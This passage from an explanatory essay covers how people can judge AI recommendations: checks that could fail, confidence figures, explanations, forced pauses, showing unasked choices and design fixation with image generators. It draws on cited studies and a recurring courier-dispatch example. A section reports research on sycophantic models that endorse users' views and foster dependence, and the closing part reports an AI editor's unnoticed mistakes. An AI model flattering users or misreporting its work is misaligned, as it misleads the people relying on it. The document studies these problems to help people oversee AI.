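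### Choosing a check that could fail

A check is useful only if faulty work is likely to fail it. Suppose one finished job in ten contains a certain fault. If every job passes the check, sound or faulty, a pass leaves the chance of a fault at 10%. If every sound job passes but only one faulty job in five does, then 90 sound jobs and two faulty ones pass out of every 100, so a pass lowers the chance of a fault to about 2%. Rerunning the supplied example in Billing was a useless check because faulty work would pass it too.

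The person checking should therefore first identify a specific way the work could be wrong, then look for something that would be different if it were wrong in that way. Writing down the expected result before looking also makes sense. In five of the tasks that Dissanayake and colleagues studied, people had evidence of the defect in front of them and did not recognise it. Nobody has tested this routine as a whole, but the dispatcher could apply it in a few minutes.

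| Possible fault | A check that would pass anyway | A check that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| The driver still has the old route | The agent's log lists the route as sent | Ask the driver to read out the next two stops |
| Arrival times ignore the diverted traffic | Every text contains an arrival time | Compare the van's arrival at the first stop with the time in the text |
| The pharmacy's text went to an old number | The phone network accepted the message | Phone the pharmacy on the number on its website |

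The dispatcher could ask the agent to write the checks, but would then have to judge whether they were any good. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 Python programmers automatic checks written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The programmers judged 74% of the correct checks accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and felt about equally confident either way. Current models write fewer bad checks, but that doesn't make a bad one easier to recognise.

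One of their examples is a check for a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. The check examined the function's answer only when it was yes, so a function that always answered no would have passed. The courier firm could make the same mistake with an automatic check that every text sent gives an arrival time before the customer closes. If the agent sends no texts, the check still passes. The dispatcher can find this problem by trying the check on deliberately wrong work, such as a practice run with the pharmacy's text left out. If the check passes, it also needs to count the texts.

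## Explanations, stated confidence and deliberate friction

Checking finished work takes time, and some harm may already have occurred by then, so many tools try to help people judge a recommendation before they accept it. Suppose the dispatcher's software proposes sending the van over the north bridge instead of round the ring road. It could add any of the following to its proposal.

| Addition | Example | How it should help |
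|---|---|---|
| Reasons | "The bridge is eleven minutes faster" | The dispatcher can spot faulty reasoning |
| Sources | A link to the council's traffic page | The dispatcher can check the facts |
| A confidence figure | "82% likely to reach the pharmacy by three" | The dispatcher can see which routes need checking |
| A contrast with an alternative | "The ring road is slower but has no weight limit" | The dispatcher can apply their own priorities |
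| A list of unasked choices | "Assumes the driver takes no lunch break" | The dispatcher can correct a wrong guess |
| A forced pause | The "Accept" button does nothing for 30 seconds | The dispatcher has time to think before agreeing |

Most of these additions also make a recommendation look more careful, whether or not it is right. To test whether an addition works, researchers therefore have to count separately how often users accept right and wrong recommendations.

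### Six additions to a meal recommendation

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested six additions to AI suggestions on 108 people with no medical expertise in diabetes, 18 for each addition. Each person answered 20 questions about which of two photographed meals would keep a diabetic person's blood sugar steadier. For each question, they chose first alone, then after seeing GPT-4o's suggestion, and again after seeing their group's addition.

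The suggestion on its own changed many answers but raised accuracy only from 64.6% to 67.5%. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 77.5%. People were about as likely to follow a bad correction as a good one. When the suggestion was right and their first choice was wrong, they switched to the right meal in 200 of 481 cases (42%). When the suggestion was wrong and their first choice was right, they switched to the wrong meal in 94 of 203 cases (46%).

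Chen and colleagues describe in words whether each of the six additions helped people follow right suggestions more than wrong ones, and they report whether accuracy improved. They don't give separate counts for each addition.

| Addition | Telling right suggestions from wrong ones | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Slight gain, possibly chance | Improved |
| Photos with each food marked and named | Slight gain, possibly chance | No clear change |
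| Confidence figures for the AI and the user | Clear gain | Improved |
| Entering one's own guesses at both figures | No clear change | No clear change |
| Questions about how the meals affect blood sugar | A gain in one passage, a loss in another | Contradictory reports |
| A chart of past results for the AI and the user | Slight loss, possibly chance | Borderline gain |

The confidence figures worked best, making people better at following right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones. People who read reasons became more accurate but showed no reliable improvement in telling right suggestions from wrong ones. One likely explanation is that a low figure gives people a quick reason to look again, whereas a language model can write a plausible argument for either meal. The other results are less certain because Chen and colleagues sometimes swap the names of their groups. The table follows their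 abstract and discussion.

The result for confidence figures might not hold in a real product. The display also showed an estimate of the user's own chance of choosing correctly, which GPT-4o made with the right answer in its instructions. A low estimate could therefore warn the user of a likely mistake, which no tool can do in this way when nobody knows the answer. The groups were also small, and each comparison was between one group's second and third choices, so a clear gain in one group and an unclear gain in another do not prove that the first group's addition is better.

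Average trust ratings were slightly lower after the task than before it in all six groups, including the group that learned to use the suggestions better, so trust ratings alone would not have shown that improvement.

### What a confidence figure needs

A confidence figure is useful if it separates safer recommendations from riskier ones. Suppose the software proposes 200 routes and 40 of them are bad. If it labels every route "80% sure", the label is accurate on average, but the dispatcher can't tell from it which routes to check. If it instead labels 100 routes "95% sure" and the other 100 "65% sure", and both labels are accurate, the first group contains five bad routes and the second contains 35. The dispatcher can then check only the second group, half of all the routes, and cover 35 of the 40 bad ones.

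A single confidence figure for a whole plan is less helpful because it doesn't show which part is doubtful. A twelve-stop route with 78% confidence might have one very uncertain stop or twelve slightly uncertain ones. Separate figures for the doubtful stops would show the dispatcher whom to phone. Designers should also be careful with cut-offs, like the red triangle that swayed the radiologists in *Who Goes First?*

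### How reasons can sell a wrong answer

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2025 experiment in which 200 people judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, with advice from a machine-learning model. About half of them also saw how much each feature of the car had affected the model's estimate. The model was right about 98% of cars in testing, so the researchers altered some of its inputs until it was right only half the time.

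Over the twelve tasks, people changed a right answer to a wrong one about once on average, and a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times. The advice was no more accurate than a coin toss, so it could hardly have helped them. The researchers also estimated several links between how clear people found the model's reasoning and how many times they switched to wrong advice. These estimates are on a common scale where 1 is one standard deviation.

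| Link from clearer reasoning to following wrong advice | Size |
|---|---|
| Direct link | −0.26 |
| Through a belief that the AI is competent | +0.21 |
| Through a feeling that the AI is responsible for the result | +0.22 |
| Total | +0.17 |

On this account, a clear explanation helps people notice flaws, but it also leads them to believe that the software is good at the job and partly responsible for the outcome. Both beliefs make careful checking feel less necessary. A dispatcher who reads a clear paragraph about traffic on the north bridge may notice that it leaves out the weight limit, or may conclude that the software accounts for everything relevant.

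This account is more convincing than the evidence for it. The researchers assigned only the explanations at random, so the links in the table are correlations, and people who already trusted the software may have rated its reasoning as clearer. People who rated the reasoning as clearer also made more switches to right advice, by the same total of 0.17. The published correlations imply that people who saw explanations made about 0.3 more switches to wrong advice and 0.1 more to right advice over the twelve cars, but both differences are small enough to be chance.

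A larger experiment with a language model found a clearer effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), explanations made the 308 participants more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Romeo and Conti's review of automation bias adds that explanations can strengthen misplaced trust when they are too technical or too simple, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

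Kim and colleagues also found that links to sources and explanations that contradicted themselves reduced acceptance of wrong answers. Readers can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject. Sources help if people open them, but often they don't. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) recounts a study of AI answer engines in which participants clicked few of the citations. Even readers who click may learn only that the software read its source correctly. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied people checking a web agent's work, one participant complained that citations force the reader to follow the agent's path. For example, a link to the council's traffic page can confirm that the north bridge is open, but the weight limit may be on a page the software didn't cite.

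Matschak and colleagues suggest several safeguards, such as warning people when an explanation may be imprecise, reminding them that the final decision is theirs, and asking them to justify a change of mind. They did not test any of these.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

The usual reply is that these experiments tested the wrong kind of explanation. On this view, people decide whether checking is worth the effort, and an explanation helps when it reduces that effort. Suppose 5% of the software's routes are bad, and a bad one loses the dispatcher an hour. A check that always finds the fault saves an average of three minutes per route. It makes sense for the dispatcher to skip the check if it takes five minutes, but to do it if an explanation cuts it to one.

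In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues report five studies in which a total of 731 people worked through mazes with advice from a simulated AI. People accepted wrong advice less often when the explanation was easy to check against the maze, and when a right answer paid more. Designers can therefore reduce over-reliance by making advice easier to check. Fok and Weld made a related argument in 2024 but concluded that explanations rarely let people verify an answer.

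To check that the bridge is eleven minutes faster, the dispatcher would have to calculate both routes again. A line such as "Bridge limit 7.5 tonnes, van 3.5 tonnes" takes a few seconds to check, because the dispatcher knows the van. People in the meal experiment could also check what the AI had identified. One participant noticed that it had identified pizza on a plate that held none, and said that "it made me want to pick the other one instead". By contrast, *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* mentions a complaint about a navigation app that labelled its route the "best route" without giving a reason, so the user had nothing to check.

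People don't always recognise which format helps them check an AI's reasoning. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people reasoning by GPT-5, a model from August 2025, in six formats. The problems involved arithmetic, logic or finding facts. The researchers planted one error in some of the solutions, and participants had to locate it or say there was none.

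| Format | Chose it as their favourite | Saw an error in correct reasoning | Found the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The plan was the most popular format, but people who read it raised more false alarms and missed more errors than people who read plain steps. A false alarm can lead someone to reject a good recommendation. One possible explanation is that a plan lets readers compare the outline with the work, and any difference between them can look like a mistake.

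The numbers are small: the plan was the most popular by only two people, and the false-alarm rates are consistent with five alarms in 26 judgements against two in 26. The difference in finding planted errors is harder to attribute to chance, although the formats also differed in length and wording. The result for plain steps agrees with the earlier experiment on school maths problems, where separating the steps seemed to account for most of the gain. Lim and colleagues also found that people were most willing to rely on the plain steps, so a format can make errors easier to find without making people less willing to rely on sound reasoning.

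### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing is meant to reach people who don't read explanations. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions with 199 people who were choosing ingredients to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. In the first version, people made a decision before seeing the AI's advice. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked. The AI was simulated and sometimes wrong.

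People accepted wrong advice less often with these versions than with ordinary explanations, though they still accepted some of it. They gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, so a forced pause may be least effective for the users least inclined to check.

Later tests suggest that what people are asked to think about matters. In the meal-planning experiment by Chen and colleagues, people who had to enter confidence figures for themselves and the AI became no better at using its advice. One said they had already made up their mind by then. Guessing a percentage takes effort but doesn't draw attention to anything in the photographs. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, prompts to examine a plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without noticeably adding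 to mental effort, although participants thought "what if" questions helped more. The result for assumption prompts fits the reasoning behind Waypoint's assumption labels.

Forcing people to pause also takes time when the recommendation is good. If the dispatcher handles 40 routes a day, a 30-second pause on each adds up to 20 minutes. If the pauses expose two bad routes, that is ten minutes for each one avoided, and the figure rises if people look at their phones instead of checking the route. Pausing only on the four routes that carry medicine would reduce the total to two minutes. Asking a question such as "What happens if the bridge is still shut at half past two?" would probably use that time better than freezing a button.

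Software could also adjust the friction to the user. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, point out that people often fail to notice when a question has moved beyond their expertise. They gave language models a profile of the user's strong and weak subjects and told them to add more warnings on the weak ones. Given a language-technology expert's profile, the software intervened on one of 30 computing questions and all 30 medical and legal ones. Given a literature professor's profile, it intervened on all 30 computing questions. No people took part, so the test shows that software can follow such a profile but not that the warnings improve decisions.

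### Showing the choices nobody asked for

A recommendation can be accurate but unsuitable for the person who receives it. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. The agent finds a real price on the right website, and the teacher checks it, but that price is for state residents and some of the children live out of state. A more capable agent might make the same mistake, because the request didn't mention where the children live.

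Such choices can change an answer. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) describes two people who asked ChatGPT to chart data by year and got opposite trends, because it had averaged each year's values in one session and added them up in the other. Users often don't realise how much the software has decided. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), several participants were surprised when a tool showed them these decisions, and one had not expected the software to decide so much without instructions.

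Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and their co-authors tested whether showing the alternatives helps. They gave 48 people who knew some statistics two research questions, including whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. Experts had defined nine defensible ways to analyse each dataset, and the results ranged from negative to positive. For one question, people saw only the analysis with the most extreme result in one direction. For the other, they saw three or all nine analyses side by side, with the choices behind each.

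The researchers measured how far people moved from their own estimate towards the extreme one:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advised estimate − first estimate)

If a dispatcher expects a delay of 40 minutes, the software predicts 60, and the dispatcher settles on 50, the weight given to the software's prediction is 10/20, or 0.5. Showing several analyses lowered the weight people gave to an extreme result by 0.28. With a 20-minute gap between the two estimates, the dispatcher would move nearly six minutes less toward the software's prediction.

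People rarely thought of the alternatives themselves. The researchers asked 48 people what they would do next, and only six named a specific different choice. People took about 138 seconds longer to review the fuller display, and they found the task harder. Showing nine analyses instead of three had no reliable further benefit, so a small sample may be enough.

The experiment was a severe test of showing people a single answer, because participants who saw one analysis always saw the most extreme of the nine. An agent that chose a typical analysis would mislead them less. Experts also prepared the alternatives, whereas an agent that generates its own may leave out an important one. Two-thirds of participants preferred the fuller display despite the extra work.

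In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried revealing an agent's choices while it was still working. Their tool, Sidecar, is a panel beside the main chat that shows short cards about decisions the user's request left open, such as the formula an agent chose for how many dishes a party needs. Other cards suggest new directions, and the user can discuss any card without interrupting the agent. Sixteen employees of a technology company used agents to build small web applications or make videos, once with the panel and once without.

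With Sidecar, the median rating for considering alternatives rose from 4 to 6 on a seven-point scale, and for feeling involved from 3.5 to 5. Mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5. Participants welcomed some of that effort because it went into the task, but they also had to work out how a card related to what the agent was doing, especially when the card concerned something several steps ahead. The panel combined decision cards with suggestions and a chat, so the experiment can't show which helped. It also didn't measure whether the finished applications and videos were better.

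Disclosure can increase reliance too. Researchers interviewed for *Atlas* (2026) handed over more work when they could see that an agent's decisions suited their research. One followed the agent's top recommendation 80% of the time when the agent listed the options with reasons. Whether that was excessive depends on how often the top recommendation was best.

A list of every choice would be too long to read, so *Vibe Visualizing* recommends showing only those that materially affect the result, next to the part they affect. The dispatcher's software could recalculate the route with a different assumption and mention the assumption only if something important changes. It might display "2.40, or 3.10 if the driver stops for lunch" next to the pharmacy's arrival time. This also gives the kind of comparison that users of a spreadsheet agent found missing in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions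 in Spreadsheets* (2026), where explanations often left out why the agent had picked one option over the others.

### Doubt, questions and disagreement

The way chatbots phrase their answers also influences people. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

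A planning tool's warnings about uncertainty are more useful when they are specific. A dispatcher who reads "I have no traffic data for the north bridge after two o'clock" knows what to look up, whereas "I'm not sure about this route" only gives them a reason to worry. The warnings also have to match the tool's actual accuracy. If every reply begins with the same caution, people will learn to skip it.

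Software can sometimes resolve a doubt by asking a question. If a question takes the dispatcher ten seconds to answer and a wrong guess takes five minutes to fix, asking saves time on average when the chance of a wrong guess is above 10/300, or about 3%. But a route may involve 30 small guesses, and answering 30 questions would take five minutes, by which point the dispatcher might prefer to plan the route by hand. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues make this argument for showing alternatives afterwards, although their experiment did not compare the two approaches. It is reasonable for the software to ask before it does something irreversible or starts a long job that depends on the answer, and to list its other guesses with the result.

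Some evidence suggests that people like an assistant that asks questions. *CollabLLM* (2025) describes a language model trained to improve the whole conversation instead of only its next reply, which led it to ask more questions and offer more suggestions. In a test with 201 people, the model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. The training changed several behaviors at once, so the questions may explain only part of these gains, and the test did not measure over-reliance.

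The opposite fault is sycophancy, or undue agreement with the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with an agreeable AI became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies as better and trusted it more. Training an assistant on user ratings could therefore make it more sycophantic.

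Planners can meet the same problem that arose in these quarrels. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* recounts a study of answer engines in which questions implying a preferred view often got answers that reinforced it. A dispatcher who types "The north bridge is the best way, isn't it?" may get three good reasons to take it. Those reasons look like independent confirmation, but the software produced them because of how the dispatcher asked. Such agreement can make a mistake very hard to correct, as it did for the teams in *AI, Take the Wheel*.

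An assistant that objected to everything would be just as uninformative. The dispatcher can reduce the risk by asking for a comparison of the bridge and the ring road without naming a favourite. A development team can test for the problem by giving the software the same two routes twice, with the user favouring the bridge in one request and the ring road in the other. If the recommendation changes with the stated preference, the software is repeating the user's opinion.

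## Keeping several options open in design work

A dispatcher choosing between the north bridge and the ring road knows the route must reach the pharmacy by three, but designers often start with a less definite goal. Suppose the courier firm wants to stop rushing to the pharmacy before it closes, and asks a designer for a cool box that keeps medicine safe in the van overnight. The designer sketches several boxes and then, almost as a joke, a locked, chilled cabinet on the pharmacy's outside wall, which a driver could fill at any hour. The cabinet removes the deadline, so the firm no longer needs the cool box. It also raises new questions, such as who holds the key.

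In design, seeing an option can change the problem. If software had answered the firm's request with eight handsome cool boxes, the designer might have picked the best one, and nobody would have drawn the cabinet. That would not be over-reliance, because none of the eight boxes is wrong. The missed option would not be visible in the finished work, so researchers who study this kind of loss measure how widely people explore.

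### Where designers use AI

Many designers divide their work into the four stages of the British Design Council's "Double Diamond". For *AI Tool Adoption and Loyalty among Product, Industrial, and UX/UI Designers*, Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami (2026) asked 337 designers at which of these stages they had used AI on their latest project. The survey ran from August 2025 to February 2026.

| Stage | Work done | Designers who used AI |
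|---|---|---|
| Discover | Research and open exploration | 248 (74%) |
| Define | Turning the findings into a problem statement | 229 (68%) |
| Develop | Generating and prototyping solutions | 179 (53%) |
| Deliver | Testing, refining and finishing | 146 (43%) |

The sample is not representative, since designers passed the survey on to one another and 43% of respondents worked in Iran. But smaller studies of students had similar results. In *Development and applications of Generative AI in architectural design studios* (2026), students used AI actively while a design was uncertain, and used it less or not at all once the design had settled. Design students in Milan used it mainly for research, writing and brainstorming, according to *A study of GenAI usage by Design Students* (2026).

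*AI Tools Adoption across the Double Diamond Workflow* (2026), which covers all 443 people who answered the same survey, found that chatbots were the most used AI tools at every stage except Develop, where image generators were used most.

Designers use AI most while they are still deciding what the problem is. A chatbot that accepts "cool box" as the problem at the Define stage rules out more options than an image generator that later draws every box in the same shape. Most experiments start after the problem has been defined, with a fixed brief such as "design a chair", so they may miss the larger effect.

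### How researchers measure design fixation

David Jansson and Steven Smith named design fixation in 1991, describing it as "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts". *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) summarises Jansson and Smith's four experiments. Everyone received the same design problem, and half also saw an example solution. Both groups produced about the same number of designs, but people who had seen the example produced designs that resembled it more. In a later experiment in the series, the group shown an example also produced less flexible and less original work.

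Researchers still use this set-up, usually with four measures. Suppose 21 designers work on the medicine problem after seeing an example cool box, and their sketches fall into 11 kinds. One designer draws five cool boxes and a cabinet.

| Measure | Calculation | This designer |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Count of ideas | 6 |
| Variety | (kinds this person drew − 1) / (kinds everyone drew − 1) | 1/10 = 0.1 |
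| Originality of one idea | 1 − share of the other people who had that kind of idea | 4 of the 20 others drew a cabinet, so 0.8 |
| Copied features in one sketch | Features repeated from the example / features the researchers track | A box with 6 of the 10 features scores 0.6 |

None of the four metrics measures quality. Copying a lid that seals well is sensible, and an idea can be original because other designers saw that it wouldn't work. The variety score also depends on how raters group the sketches. A rater who put round and square boxes in separate groups would give this designer a higher score.

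### Sketching with an image generator

In May 2023, Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues used these measures to test Midjourney V4, an image generator that is now far out of date. They asked 60 people with some experience of visual design, mostly students, to spend 20 minutes sketching as many avatar ideas as they could for a kind and intelligent chatbot. Everyone saw an example, a cute robot with 14 features that the researchers tracked. Twenty people worked without help, 20 could search Google Images, and 20 could use Midjourney.

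The table shows the study's statistical estimates converted into everyday units. The last column gives the estimated probability that using Midjourney led to a worse result than working without help.

| Measure | No help | Image search | Midjourney | Probability that Midjourney did harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features copied in a typical sketch, out of 14 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 4.9 | Over 99% |
| Kinds of idea per person | 3.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 86% |
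| Other people with the same kind of idea, out of 59 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 97% |

The clearest result is the extra copying, about one and a half more features per sketch. The drop in variety is less certain, and Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call the drop in originality negligible. They put the probability that Midjourney reduced the number of sketches at 76%, but much of that reduction came from time spent writing prompts. People with Midjourney were about as productive per minute of sketching as people without help.

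Image search increased the number of copied features nearly as much as Midjourney did, and the gap of 0.3 features is well within the margin of error. Image search probably reduced the number of sketches more than Midjourney did. The experiment is therefore better evidence against looking at finished pictures during a short sketching session than against AI in particular.

The prompts show how the copying came about. Participants wrote 117 prompts, averaging three and a half words. In 44% they reused words from the brief, such as "kind" or "caring", and in 57% they asked for a robot or a chatbot, like the one in the example. Midjourney returned robots, and 44% of its pictures resembled the example. The more of the example's features a set of pictures contained, the more the person's next sketch contained (a correlation of 0.56). One participant said, "I would just kind of copy it and then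 tweak it a little bit".

Some people avoided copying the example robot but copied the AI-generated pictures instead. One typed "goddess" into Midjourney, a prompt unrelated to robots, and drew three similar women's faces that closely followed its pictures. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this fixation displacement. Their main measure counts only features of the original robot, so it misses this effect and may understate how much the pictures narrowed people's ideas. It may also overstate fixation, since a person could draw a robot with two arms because that suits a chatbot, not because the example had them.

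Current image generators follow detailed prompts far better than Midjourney V4 did. That helps a designer who already has an unusual idea, but a generic prompt such as "kind robot" will still produce typical images of kind robots.

### Repetition in the models, and across their users

The software itself can keep producing similar designs. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI*, asked ten novice designers to create innovative office chairs, using GPT-4o to write descriptions and Midjourney to draw the chairs. The researchers compared the 96 resulting chairs with 105 office chairs recognised in the Red Dot design contest.

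GPT-4o kept returning to the same themes. A request for a bamboo chair produced an "ergonomic structure", and a request for a soft, cosy "cloud" chair produced sleek furniture for a technology firm. Only two of the 96 pictures showed the chair from the front, and most showed it at 45 degrees. By the paper's measure of difference between pictures, the AI chairs varied about 15% less in shape than the contest chairs and 17% less in colour, but only 2% less in texture.

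The main figure for the descriptions is weaker evidence. Chen, Song and colleagues counted the keywords that appeared in only one of the two collections, and reported that these made up 67.4% of the AI vocabulary and 78.2% of the contest vocabulary. The collections shared 86 keywords, so the one with more keywords overall was bound to score higher. The contest entries had 398 different keywords and the AI descriptions had 266, partly because the contest entries used more keywords per chair. The comparison is also between professionals' prizewinning work and what ten novices made in about half an hour. Some of the repetition arose because nearly all the novices pasted GPT-4o's prompts into Midjourney unchanged.

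Research on many users provides better evidence. *FocusGen* (2026) summarises an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which access to a language model improved people's individual creative work but made it more alike from person to person. Later research confirmed the effect with several models. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026), a review of innovation research, gives two likely causes. Models learn from one large collection of text, so separate sessions draw on the same ideas. Companies then train the models on people's ratings, and raters may favour familiar answers.

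A single user can't see that other users are getting similar designs. If 50 courier firms each ask a chatbot how to deliver medicine after hours, each may get a better cool box than it would have designed on its own, but the 50 boxes will be similar. This matters little for a firm that just needs a box, but more for a company that sells boxes and wants to stand out, or for a contest that relies on entrants trying different things.

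### Stronger and weaker design teams

The benefit of computed advice also depends on how skilled the designers already are. *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams* (Zhang, Raina and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with teams of engineers who worked together remotely, some with advice from a deep-learning system. Partway through, the researchers abruptly changed the problem. The AI improved the performance of weaker teams before the change, but it lowered the performance of stronger teams throughout.

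Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams* summarizes this line of research, in which teams designed truss bridges (frameworks of connected beams). Teams with the AI started ahead, but teams without it later caught up or overtook them. The summary attributes the stronger teams' losses to mental overload and misplaced confidence, which it calls an "illusion of success".

Part of the pattern could come from how good the AI's suggestions were compared with each team's own work. Suppose the suggestions lead to bridges that score 60 out of 100. A team that would score 40 alone gains by following them. A team that would score 80 alone but follows them a quarter of the time drops to 75, unless it can tell which ones to refuse. If so, a better AI would help more teams, and current models are much more capable than a specialised system from 2021. The change of problem is a separate difficulty,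 because even an excellent AI gives poor advice if nobody has told it that the bridge must now cross a wider river.

A later experiment had the opposite result. *Decoding the agility of artificial intelligence-assisted human design teams* (2022) found that teams with AI performed better, coped better with disruptions to the team and explored more of the possible solutions. They also put more effort into handling information, which the paper sums up as AI helping people "think more and act less". The results may differ because the disruption here affected the team, so the AI's advice could still fit the problem, whereas in the earlier experiment the problem itself changed. Nobody has tested that explanation directly, but it gives a design team a reason to recheck the software's suggestions whenever the brief changes.

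### Sketching first, and keeping images rough

The simplest countermeasure is to draw something before asking the software. *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026), on people designing health displays with generative AI, points out that once an interface appears on screen, an open problem narrows to responding to that interface, and that a researcher may then mistake the model's choices for the user's wishes. Sketching first at least records what the person wanted beforehand. The pilots who had to draw their own routes also explored more than those who could ask for one.

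Sketching first has a drawback, because people also become attached to their own first ideas. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people stuck more closely to their own ideas than to examples. One careful drawing of a cool box may therefore be worse preparation than five scribbles of different things. None of the studies of image generators described here compared sketching first with generating first, so the advice rests on these indirect results.

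The evidence for rough images is somewhat better, though most of it predates generative AI. Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and colleagues (2025), citing earlier research in *Imagining Design Workflows in Agentic AI Futures*, report that designers follow concrete examples more closely than abstract ones. Cheng and colleagues found in an experiment that partial or unfinished pictures led to less fixation and more varied ideas. Image generators, by contrast, turn vague ideas into finished-looking pictures by default. Seven product designers at a car manufacturer complained that generated designs looked "too complete" to build on, so they could only accept or discard them.

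### Analogies and Inkspire

Those complaints led to Inkspire, a drawing tool that combines rough images with analogies. Lin, Kittur and colleagues (2025) describe and test it in *Inkspire*. A designer types a subject and a theme, such as "car" and "protective", and GPT-4 suggests objects from nature, architecture and fashion that convey the theme, such as a tortoise or a bunker. The designer picks one and starts to draw, and the software generates a new picture after every stroke. It also places a faint outline of each picture under the drawing, which the designer can trace or ignore.

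Early on, the software has to cope with a sketch that is barely there. It sets how closely the image model should follow its input with this formula, where *n* is the number of strokes so far:

*G*(*n*) = 7 − 4 × 0.5^(*n*/3)

The value is 3 on a blank canvas, 5 after three strokes and about 6.6 after ten. The model can therefore suggest many kinds of cars when the designer has drawn only a line, and its suggestions stay closer to the designer's own car as the drawing fills in.

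Six professional designers and six novices each designed a lamp and a chair, one with Inkspire and the other with an ordinary tool that had a prompt box and a canvas. On seven-point scales, they rated Inkspire 5.8 on average for exploration and 5.9 for inspiration, compared with 3.8 and 4.0 for the ordinary tool. With the ordinary tool, people drew about 60 strokes and tended to lengthen the same prompt, such as from "serenity lamp" to "serenity lamp with clear glass and black base". With Inkspire, they drew about 17 strokes, and one person's chair prompts moved from silk to a river to a waterfall.

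People also rated their finished designs higher with Inkspire, at 5.9 against 4.6, but with 12 people that gap could be chance, and no independent judge rated the designs. The prompts were more varied partly because the menu supplies ten different objects at a time. The study didn't test the analogies, the outlines and the instant pictures separately, so it offers little guidance to a team that can build only one of them. Lin and colleagues noticed that people still followed a single thread of ideas, and that the tool didn't let them return to an earlier analogy or develop two side by side.

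### Choosing options that differ

Showing several options at once helps little if they are all versions of one idea. Suppose a model produces 20 answers to the medicine problem, and 16 of them are cool boxes. If the software shows four at random, there is a 38% chance that all four are cool boxes. It would be better for the software to group the answers by how they solve the problem and show one from each group: keep the medicine cold in the van, leave it in a cabinet, hand it to a shop that stays open, or deliver it in the morning.

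The model also has to produce different answers. De Freitas and colleagues describe two kinds of prompt that help. The first asks the model to list short ideas, revise them to be bolder and more distinct, and then write them out in full. This makes ideas within a session considerably more varied. Giving people the same instruction has almost no effect, which is a good reason to build it into the software rather than teach it to users. The second asks the model to answer as a particular person, such as a software engineer who collects stamps. This makes separate sessions less alike, though some personas work better than others.

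There can be a trade-off between variety and quality. De Freitas and colleagues report that design contests get better work on average, but less original work, when entrants can see the leading entries. As a compromise, they suggest showing designers AI-made variants that keep a successful design's core but change its look, so that designers can learn from the composition without copying the surface. Lin and colleagues mention a similar trade-off in DesignAID, a tool that searches for diverse ideas. People found it more inspiring than a search engine but rated its ideas as less valuable.

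Some tools let users vary a design with sliders or lists of qualities. In an experiment on dress design by Davis and colleagues, designers preferred buttons and sliders to text prompts and explored more creative ideas with them. *FocusGen* argues that such tools cover only the dimensions somebody has already thought of. A designer can adjust the size, colour and insulation of a cool box without thinking of the cabinet. *FocusGen* instead simulates a focus group of different personas. A real pharmacist might do as well, for example by asking why the medicine has to stay in the van.

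### Knowing what changed between versions

Comparing options is only useful if the designer knows how they differ. Chen and Kristensson (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Confabulations and the Perception-Reality Gap*, tested this with 24 people who were not expert designers. Participants wore virtual-reality headsets and edited three scenes by talking to software built on GPT-5.2. Afterwards they estimated how many mistakes the software had made, and the researchers compared the estimates with a replay of every edit.

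| Scene and task | Exchanges with a mistake | Median mistakes per person | Median number people reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office: arrange furniture to match a picture | 24% | 6 | 2 |
| Loft: change materials to suit a style | 11% | 1 | 0 |
| City: add buildings to form a district | 41% | 10.5 | 4 |

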